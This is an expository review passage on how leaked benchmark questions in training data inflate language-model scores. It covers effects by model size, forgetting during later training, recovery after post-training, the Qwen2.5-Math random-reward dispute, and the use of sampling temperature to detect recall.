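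One comparison goes against the pattern that larger models gain more. On a news summarisation test, one copy raised the smaller model's score for overlap with the reference summaries from 24.76 to 28.80. With 60 copies, the larger model's score rose only from 27.47 to 28.43. However, the two models trained on different selections of text, and the larger one started with a higher score, so size may not explain the difference.

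Jiang and colleagues also reported that the smaller model's scores on MMLU, SQuAD and SST-2 rose at first but began to fall after about 10 copies. At 20 copies, some were lower than without any leak. They caution that this may not hold for every dataset and corpus. Bordt and colleagues found that the gain grew at every step up to 144 copies. Their result is the better guide to how copies affect a multiple-choice score, because their questions were in exactly the form used for testing and their scores were well above the rate for guessing.

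### Larger models

Later experiments extend the pattern to models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment with models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the effect again grew with size. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens (about seven times the compute-optimal amount), gained about 1 point from four copies and 19 from 144. The compute-optimal model of similar size in the table above gained 15.6 and 43.3. The next section explains how further training reduces the effect.

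In the Hubble experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion one at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a test of short-answer factual questions. All the inserted material, including biographies and book passages as well as test questions, made up 0.08% of the training tokens. Wei and colleagues found almost no improvement on unseen questions from the same tests, and on WinoGrande, accuracy on unseen questions fell.

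*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that scores on written mathematics problems also rise with model size and the number of copies of the test set in the pretraining data.

### Translation

The largest difference between sizes comes from a study of machine translation, in which the model has to write a whole sentence instead of choosing an option. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of text in several languages. They found that around 10% of the test sentences were already in this text and removed those from the test. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints with 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining test sentences mixed in.

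BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. When the original sentences leaked together with their translations, BLEU scores rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. It was also more sensitive to a single leaked copy.

To separate recall from the benefit of practice, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the following year's sentences, which had not leaked. The average gains on the leaked test were up to 26 BLEU points larger than those on the new one. Most of the largest gains therefore came from recall.

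The model needed to see each original together with its translation to get the full gain. Leaking only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects, and extra copies didn't increase them. Leaking both in separate places produced a larger gain than leaking the translations alone, but a smaller one than leaking the complete pairs. These results fit the idea that recall depends on linking an answer to its question, but they also suggest that a model can make some of these links itself.

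A model also needs some familiarity with the material to recall it. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked test sentences in Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, three languages they had deliberately left out of the pretraining data. Even 100 copies had almost no effect on the larger model. Its BLEU score for translating Yoruba into English was 1.4 without the leak and 1.3 with it. The model had probably not learned to represent these languages well enough to tell one sentence from another. It did have enough capacity, since it had memorised many sentences in other languages.

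Among the languages the models could already translate, the leak helped more where the clean score was lower. Translations from English into other languages had lower clean scores than translations into English, and they gained more. A model therefore seems to need some competence before it can benefit from a leak, but beyond that point a lower clean score leaves more room for improvement.

The ratio of 2.5 may not hold for other models or training runs. Both models trained on the same text, about 16 times the compute-optimal amount for the smaller model and twice the compute-optimal amount for the larger one. With less training, the smaller model would probably have kept more of what it had memorised. Kocyigit and colleagues also trained each model from only one random starting point and with one ordering of the data. They warn that a change of several BLEU points can mean different things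 at different parts of the scale, and that the trend may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

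## What later training does to leaked questions

Most developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, so a model may process trillions of tokens of other text after it trains on a leaked question. That later text can remove the leak's entire measurable gain from the base model's score, but post-training can then restore part of it.

### How the gain fades

Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times its compute-optimal budget of about 2.5 billion tokens. They inserted all the leaked questions during the second budget, and after that the model saw only fresh web text. At first, the loss was much lower on leaked questions than on held-out ones. After one more budget of training, this difference had shrunk considerably, but the model was still more accurate on leaked questions, however many times it had seen them. After five further budgets,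 the difference in accuracy was no longer measurable, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

The gain also disappears when the copies are scattered through the whole run, if the run is long enough. With 12 copies of each question, the same small model gained 18 points when it trained on two budgets, but its gain was within the margin of error when it trained on 15 budgets.

Bordt and colleagues tested whether larger models behave the same way using OLMo-7B, an openly documented model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or 17.5 times the compute-optimal amount. They took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from partway through that training run and trained it on four copies of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PiQA. Accuracy on the four tests rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed ordinary training for 25,000 steps (13% of the training that remained), and 87% of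 the gain disappeared. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, the model was no longer significantly better than the uncontaminated one. On HellaSwag and PiQA, about 2 points of the gain remained.

OLMo-1B, a smaller model in the same family, gained 15 points from the leak and lost 96% of them within 1% of its remaining training. Stretching its curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio between the two models' parameter counts, aligned it closely with the curve for OLMo-7B. This suggests that a model with six times as many parameters needs about six times as much new text to lose the gain from a leak. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the earlier finding that larger models gain more from the same leak in the same amount of text.

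### Repetition and timing

The effect of a leak fades more when later training uses new text. In another version of the small-model experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, and the difference in loss between leaked and held-out questions levelled off above zero. Earlier studies had found that models never completely forget some examples, possibly because many of those studies trained on one dataset several times. A developer who repeats a small, carefully chosen dataset can therefore expect less fading than from the same number of new tokens.

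The spacing of the copies also matters. In the runs with scattered leaks, Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose copies happened to fall mostly early, mostly late or evenly across training. Early copies produced the smallest gain, as expected, but evenly spread copies produced a larger gain than late ones.

Wei and colleagues tested timing more directly in the Hubble experiments. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and confined the inserted material to a different part of training for each model. When the material appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than a model trained with the same material spread throughout.

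The two experiments made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage of even spacing. Bordt and colleagues sorted questions whose copies had all been scattered at random, so even the "late" ones usually had some early copies. Wei and colleagues packed every copy into the last quarter of training. Spacing seems to help a model retain a question over a long run, while copies packed in just before the end leave it little time to forget.

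Wei and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with the same material inserted in both cases. On nearly every task, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 500-billion-token runs.

### Weight decay

Part of the fading comes from the way developers update a model's parameters. Most use an optimiser called AdamW, which does two things at every training step. It shrinks each parameter slightly, which is known as weight decay, and then it adds a change calculated from the latest training text:

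new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × update

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. An update made at step t becomes part of the parameters, so every later step shrinks it too. By step T, the fraction that remains is

w = (1 − η(t+1)λ) × (1 − η(t+2)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ)

Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−nλη), where n is the number of later steps and η is now their average learning rate. The fraction must therefore have fallen to ε or below once

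n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (λη)

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of what remains of an old update. Half of the update is gone after about 23,000 steps, and 95% is gone after about 100,000 (ln(1/0.05) / 0.00003). A run of 2 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens per step has 500,000 steps, so at these settings little would be left of any update from the first three-quarters of the run.

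To test whether weight decay causes forgetting, Bordt and colleagues continued training their contaminated small model with four different strengths of decay. Stronger decay made the model forget the leaked questions much faster. At the strongest setting, they could follow the process over 120 steps, compared with tens of thousands at the usual setting of 0.1. In all four cases, the model's advantage on leaked questions shrank faster than the formula predicted the updates themselves would.

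Weight decay therefore cannot be the only cause of the fading. When the researchers turned it off, most of the advantage still faded, though more slowly, and a small but statistically significant part remained after five further budgets. Training on new text presumably overwrites the leaked answers by changing the parameters that hold them. The formula also leaves out an effect that can help preserve the advantage, since an early update can influence all later training even after its own contribution has shrunk to nothing.

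For large models, the formula is a rule of thumb. Bordt and colleagues applied it to published training settings and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. For Llama they had to assume a weight decay of 0.1. They checked the formula against measured forgetting only for exact copies of benchmark questions in the 124-million-parameter model. They warn that models may forget random strings or unique personal details differently.

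### Leaks near the end of training

The formula gives the fraction of an update that survives, but the update's original size also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so text in the last few steps changes the parameters very little. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the surviving fraction w by ηλ at the step where the model saw the text.

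They trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, then measured each finished model's loss on every batch of its own training data. A lower loss indicates that the model retained more of a batch. The loss was close to that on unseen text for early batches, fell to a low point for later ones, and often rose again at the very end. A formula that combined the weights above with the position in training predicted the shape of these curves with a correlation of about 0.98. The dip was shallower in models trained on more tokens per parameter, which fits the finding that long training weakens the effect of a leak.

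In one test, Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. They trained ten models, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. Models learned most from that text when it came just before the cut, where they retained their training data best. Applying these results to leaked questions is an inference, because the experiments measured loss on ordinary text and code, but training updates the model by the same arithmetic in both cases.

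In the Llama 3 result described earlier, adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered only 40 million tokens at 16 million tokens per step, or about three steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.0000008 and fell to zero. A model of any size could hardly have learned anything from the added data under those conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence that such data helps small models more than large ones.

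A leak is riskiest late in training, but before the learning rate gets close to zero. Many developers add extra mathematics, code and instruction data at about that point, and such data is likely to contain copies of benchmark problems. For a small model trained on trillions of tokens, a few dozen leaked problems in that late mixture could matter more than thousands in the web text at the start.

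### Dose, capacity and the saving in loss

By 2025, researchers had evidence both that leaks raise scores substantially and that they hardly matter. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for both findings in a workshop paper, *The Contamination Paradox*. They argue that how much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its "incentive", meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss relative to everything else it could learn.

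The reduction in average loss from memorising leaked questions depends largely on the dose. A single copy of the questions made up 0.003% of the training text for the 774-million-parameter model. If memorising them lowered the loss on each of their tokens by 3 units, the average loss over all training text would fall by 0.00009. With 15 times as much other text, it would fall by only 0.000006, and almost any improvement in predicting ordinary English would lower it more. A larger model has enough capacity both to memorise the questions and to improve on ordinary English, as in the knapsack comparison of Gu and colleagues.

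*The Contamination Paradox* models this as a dose-response relationship, as pharmacologists do with drugs. The response is the benchmark score, and model size determines how strongly the dose affects it. This accounts for the main results so far. A compute-optimal model gets a much larger dose than an overtrained model of the same size, so its score rises much more.

When a leak is concentrated at one point in training, its effect depends on the amount and kind of training that follow, as well as on the dose and the size of the model. The Hubble models with leaks in the first and last quarters of training had the same number of parameters and received the same dose, but only one of them memorised the material. A dose-response curve therefore works best for leaks scattered evenly through training.

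### Post-training can reopen the gap

Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting by the accuracy of base models. In slides from a 2025 talk, Bordt listed as an open question whether a model keeps some latent knowledge of the forgotten questions and could "remember" them again. The answer would matter in practice because most people use models that have gone through post-training.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) used four released base models to test what later training does to leaked questions, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pretraining two versions of each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For only one of the versions, they included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (a collection of short Python programming problems) within the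 first 2 billion tokens.

As expected, the contaminated models' scores jumped after training on the test questions and then fell back. Kocyigit and Yildirim found no consistent difference between the contaminated models and their uncontaminated twins at the end of pretraining. They then gave both versions the same post-training, which contained no test questions. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions in the benchmarks' training splits. They trained others with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. The rewards were mainly for correct answers and the required format.

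After post-training, the contaminated models were ahead again. The gap was more than 2 points on both mathematics and code, except for Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-0.5B also had the largest gap, 4 points. For the other models, the gap was wider after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

The two methods also differed in whether the contaminated models' advantage extended beyond the leaked tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested the models on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, neither of which they had leaked. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, so it was inflation. After reinforcement learning, the models also had an advantage on the other two tests, though a smaller one. In mathematics, the difference between the advantages on GSM8K and GSMPlus grew with model size after supervised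 fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it shrank with size and even became negative.

Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can turn leaked material into more general skill. They suspect that the leaked problems helped because they were high-quality training data in exactly the evaluation's format. The GSMPlus result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, and a model that partly remembers an original solution has an advantage on the edited version. HumanEval is more independent of MBPP, so the pattern there is harder to attribute to recall.

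The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. For two models that each score around 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the formula Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either side of the difference, so most of the individual gaps could be chance. That interval is probably too wide because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. But it also leaves out the variation between training runs, which the researchers did not measure. The best evidence for a real effect is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction across two model families and two subjects.

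A leak might not return after much longer training. The models in this study trained on 23 billion tokens after the leak, or roughly 6,000 steps. Even at the settings in the worked example above, weight decay would have left about 84% of the leaked updates in place, and Kocyigit and Yildirim used a small learning rate, which slows decay further. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 23 billion tokens is also less than a third of a compute-optimal budget, whereas the experiment that removed all trace of 144 copies ran for five such budgets. The later text had probably hidden the leaked answers without erasing them. Nobody has yet shown whether post-training can recover a leak from the first tenth of a run of several hundred thousand steps.

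One kind of later training, distillation, seems to remove leaks. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so a teacher that has seen a test could pass the leak on to a student that hasn't. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* finds that distillation largely removed the advantage from the leak in most cases. The advantage did carry over on some benchmarks, mainly those whose test questions differ a lot from their training questions.

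### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it is to identify recalled answers in a model whose training data is secret. Many researchers have used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, to test new forms of reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH. Its score started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

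Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever raised its score. Training with them did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, and often made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained much less on newer problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points to its score on the 2024 edition of the AIME competition. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the various uninformative rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

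Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that leakage was the main reason. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models completed the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems for which they did. AMC is another mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a collection of problems whose May 2025 version was newer than the Qwen models.

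| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from these incomplete texts, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly. A model cannot work out an answer when much of the question is missing, so this is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, probably with solutions.

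It is harder to show that this exposure caused the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues proposed instead that random rewards helped by making the model write code more often. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Simply making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points.

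Both sides agree on how random rewards could strengthen a habit the model already has. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far training can move a token's probability in one round, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out on average until the probability crosses one of these limits. GRPO then blocks any push further out, so only pushes back towards the old value have an effect. For a token with an old probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and training can cross either. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and that effect is to raise the probability. Training therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared and results varied by chance from run to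 run.

Wu and colleagues say those likely tokens contained memorised answers, while Shao and colleagues emphasise habits such as writing code. The Qwen model stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of the answers alone would not explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the same problems with a different story. Exposure may have taught the model a method that it linked to familiar wording, in which case both accounts are partly right.

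To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Rewards for accurate answers produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that strong mathematical ability cannot explain the MATH-500 result, since it should have helped here too. The experiment does not establish this, because random rewards could have failed for reasons unrelated to leakage. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, unlike competition mathematics, and for the accurate rewards the researchers used a graded scale instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

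Later work has found effects of random rewards that leakage is less likely to explain. Chen and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2026) propose a model of how such rewards can help even without contamination. They find that clipping makes a model's outputs more confident, but that more confidence is not enough to improve its score. They also note that the official report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, as they also did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These prompts contained no benchmark questions, so the instruction itself must have brought out behaviour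 that training could reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the gain from random rewards. It considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The meaning of the gain is less disputed. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability.

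The starting score was also misleadingly low because the prompt was unsuitable, so much of what looked like learning was recovery from that prompt. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt, without any training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Added to the starting score of 49.4%, that gives 68.8%, just short of the 70.8% the model reached with random rewards. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the base model scored far better without the official chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation.

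The score recovered with a better prompt may still be inflated. If the model remembers MATH-500 solutions, some of the 68.8% comes from memory, and neither experiment measures how much. The gaps of 2 to 4 points that Kocyigit and Yildirim found are a poor guide, because they came from five copies of a test, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how many copies of MATH-500 the Qwen models saw. To find the score without inflation, researchers would need an otherwise identical version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained without those problems.

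## When the answer has to be written out: leaked mathematics problems

A slight shift in probability can change which of four options a model picks, but it rarely turns a wrong written solution into a right one. To gain from a leak, the model has to reproduce enough of the remembered solution to reach the final answer. This is one reason why the leaked GSM8K test helped phi-1.5 too little to keep its score from falling.

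In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many copies of a test such recall requires. The paper extends their workshop paper, *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks* (2025). In their experiments, small models needed about a hundred copies, and the length of the solution and the method used to sample the model's words could still cancel the gain in score.

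### Ten copies do little, a hundred do a lot

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models but none of Alibaba's trained parameters or data. The training text was educational web pages mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems. Each problem came with its worked solution, in the format of the evaluation. The leaked text replaced web text, so adding copies did not change the total number of training tokens. The models then wrote out solutions, and the researchers scored the final answers.

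Accuracy stayed very low with up to about 10 copies and rose sharply at about 100. Larger models scored higher. In Bordt and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, a 350-million-parameter model, almost the same size as the largest one here, gained 25 points from 12 copies. Ranking options therefore seems to require far fewer copies than writing solutions, although the two experiments also differed in subject and in the amount of leaked text.

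The highest numbers of copies are far larger than an accidental leak could plausibly produce. If a problem and its solution take about 280 tokens, one copy of the test is 1.4 million tokens and 3,162 copies are 4.4 billion. A compute-optimal run for the largest model would use 6.9 billion tokens, and the leaked test would make up almost two-thirds of them at 3,162 copies, 2% at 100 copies and 0.02% at one.

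Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the contaminated models on MATH problems that they had reworded or given new numbers. Scores returned to the level of models trained without the leak. The researchers conclude that the gains came from superficial memorisation, not generalisation. The check rules out a large gain in skill, but it could hardly have shown partial learning, because the clean models scored almost zero and a model that had learned a little mathematics from the leaked solutions would probably have scored almost zero too.

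Each combination of size and number of copies had only one model, so the results do not show how much scores vary between training runs. The jump is too large to be chance, but the exact number of copies at which it begins is uncertain.

The work also exposed an error in a widely used evaluation program, EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. Its MATH scoring code removed the formatting command that marks the final answer before calling a parser that relied on that command. As a result, the parser failed on some correct answers, and the program marked them wrong. Even the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%. The developers corrected the error in August 2025, but MATH scores from earlier versions may be too low, which is another reason to compare published results carefully.

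### One copy against unlimited clean training

The effect of a leak shows up much earlier in the loss than in accuracy. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' loss on the MATH test set:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the compute used in training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and only E remains. Researchers call E the irreducible error because it is the loss that the curve predicts for a model with unlimited compute. E stays above zero because no reader could fully predict the next word of a text they had never seen. A model that has memorised the text can predict its next word, so a leak lowers E.

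Without a leak, E was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% for each correct token. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347, or 96.6% per token. A single copy brought the models' loss below 3.594. So, according to the fit, a small model trained on one copy of the test predicts the test's text better than any model trained on the clean web pages could, with any amount of compute.

This result concerns loss, not accuracy. If one copy lowers the loss from 3.6 to 3.4, the typical probability of a correct token rises from 2.7% to 3.3%, and a model still has no realistic chance of writing out a 200-token solution. The models with one copy did score near the floor.

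The comparison with unlimited compute also depends on extrapolating the curve. The fit covers five model sizes spanning a factor of ten, and a small change in the curve's shape could change E considerably. The value 3.594 looks too high to be a real limit, because models with billions of parameters and more mathematics in their training data almost certainly predict MATH solutions better than that. The number is best read as a limit for this corpus and these training settings, if the curve continues as fitted.

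The single-copy result seems to conflict with *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), which argues that word-for-word memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion. The researchers resumed training Pythia models, a family of openly documented language models, with a new text in the first batch. They then prompted the models with pieces of the text and measured the longest exact continuation. At its peak, a 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens. When the researchers shuffled the tokens to remove any natural structure, it reproduced about 5.

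Huang and colleagues also examined texts that a Pythia model could recite even though they seemed very rare in its training data. More than half followed a template, and the prompt usually contained the parts that varied. Others were variants of more common texts or followed a pattern such as a number sequence. The model could complete many of these texts without having memorised them.

Both results can be true, because a model can have a lower average loss without reciting anything. Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle why the results differ, but they suggest that the ratio of leaked text to the rest of the corpus may also matter.

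A model can memorise a text and still have almost no chance of reciting it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from books in its training data with those it gave to passages from comparable books that were not. For some books, a probability above 10⁻²⁷, an average of about 29% per token, was higher than predictability alone could explain. The model had clearly memorised something of the passage, but nobody could sample it often enough to see the passage appear.

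### Surviving every token

To write out a memorised solution, a model has to choose the right token again and again. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has the same loss F, the probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens is

P = exp(−F × T)

A loss of 0.05 means that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95%. The probability of reproducing a 100-token solution is then exp(−5), or about 1 in 148. For a 400-token solution, it is exp(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, which is more than three million times lower.

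This simple case is too pessimistic for a well-memorised text, because the loss usually falls along the solution. Each correct token gives the model more evidence of which text it is reproducing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most models the loss at position t fitted

loss at t = F + A × t^(−β)

where F is now the level towards which the loss falls, A sets how far above that level it starts, and β sets how quickly it drops. Adding up the losses gives the probability of the whole solution:

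P ≈ exp(−F × (T − 1) − A/(1 − β) × (T^(1−β) − 1))

The researchers distinguish three regimes. In "exponentially fast decoherence", the loss never falls close to zero, so each extra token adds to the risk of an error, and the model has almost no chance of completing a long solution. In "brittle memorisation", the loss approaches zero, but so slowly that its total over the solution keeps growing. The model can reproduce fairly long solutions, but its chance of success still falls towards zero as they get longer. In "deterministic lock-in", the loss falls so fast that the total stops growing, so a model that gets the opening right will probably finish the solution, however long it is. The following table illustrates the three regimes with invented values.

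| Regime | Loss at position t | Chance of reproducing 100 tokens | Chance of reproducing 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decoherence | 0.05 throughout | 0.67% | 0.0000002% |
| Brittle memorisation | 0.1 × t^(−0.5) | 17% | 2.2% |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0.1 × t^(−1.5) | 84% | 83% |

More copies move a model from the first regime towards the third. Scores on the MATH problems, whose solutions ranged from 15 to 1,949 tokens, fell as solution length increased. They fell exponentially to the noise floor when there were few copies, but more slowly, roughly as a power of the length, when there were many. Longer solutions also needed more copies to reach the same score.

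The formula fails at the extremes. When the largest model was trained on 3,162 copies of the test set, its loss was only about 0.001 per token, but it rose sharply late in the longest solutions. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach 800 tokens, and these were harder to memorise than the rest. The average loss at late positions therefore comes from a more difficult set of problems than the average at early positions.

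The benchmark also doesn't require exact reproduction. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so a model can change a phrase in the middle, return to the memorised solution and still be marked correct. P therefore explains how accuracy changes with length better than it predicts the score.

### Why sampling temperature matters

The evaluator decides how to turn a model's probabilities into text. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. With sampling, it adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, then draws a token at random according to them. At temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while one above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero.

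Greedy decoding is ideal for recall. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it gives one continuation a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. If the memorised token is the most probable at every step, the model reproduces the whole solution every time, even though sampling at temperature 1 might almost never produce it. The next table continues the example with a loss of 0.05 per token, assuming that each memorised token has only one alternative, with the remaining 5% of the probability.

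| Temperature | Chance of the right token at each step | 100-token solution | 400-token solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 77% | 35% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 0.67% | 0.0000002% |
| 1.5 | 87.9% | 0.0002% | practically zero |

The measured scores followed this pattern, staying stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then falling quickly. At temperature 1, the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models with no leak. The correlation between a model's test loss and its accuracy also weakened at high temperatures and was close to zero above a temperature of 1.

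Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, going from temperature 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The fortyfold drop presumably comes from a smaller model or is an average over several, since a model that keeps about half its accuracy on short solutions can hardly lose nearly all of it overall.

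Temperature can also move a model from one regime to another. When a memorised token is almost certain, its loss is roughly the combined probability of all other tokens. Temperature raises that small probability to the power 1/τ, so a loss that falls as t^(−β) at temperature 1 falls roughly as t^(−β/τ) at temperature τ. If β is 0.8, the total loss keeps growing at temperature 1 and recall is brittle, but at temperature 0.5 the exponent becomes 1.6, so the total levels off and the model locks in.

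Counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can restore some of the inflation that a high temperature removes, mainly for short answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines recall by the number of attempts a user needs before a text is likely to appear. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For the 100-token solution at temperature 1, q is 0.67%, so 100 attempts give a 49% chance of success and 341 attempts give 90%. The 400-token solution would take about a billion attempts to reach 90%.

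### Temperature as a test for recall

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could look for leaks by raising the sampling temperature and checking whether the score collapses. This method needs no access to the training data. However, the added randomness can also derail a model that is working out an answer, even if it can recover by taking a different route. The clean models in this experiment scored close to zero, so the experiment could not show how far a capable clean model's score would fall. A fall in the score would be stronger evidence of a leak if the same model's score fell much less on new problems of similar length and difficulty.

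An existing method called CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) has the model answer a question once with greedy decoding and 50 times at temperature 0.8, then counts how many of the 50 answers are nearly identical to the greedy one. If most are, the model has probably memorised the answer. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters after fine-tuning them on known leaks of GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH.

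With one copy of each leaked problem, CDD could not distinguish leaked problems from clean ones. Its accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model was between 50% and 53% for every benchmark and fine-tuning method, compared with 50% for guessing. But on GSM8K, after full fine-tuning on one copy, the model's loss on the question text separated leaked from clean problems perfectly. The model had learned from the leak but could not recite the solution, just as the loss in Schaeffer's experiment fell long before accuracy rose.

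Sela found that, with ten copies and full fine-tuning, CDD was right 96% of the time on GSM8K, 72% on HumanEval and 51% on MATH, which has the longest solutions of the three. Length can't be the only reason for the low accuracy on MATH, because CDD reached 83% there when Sela trained a large set of add-on parameters instead of the whole model. Varied answers are therefore poor evidence that a small model wasn't trained on the test set.

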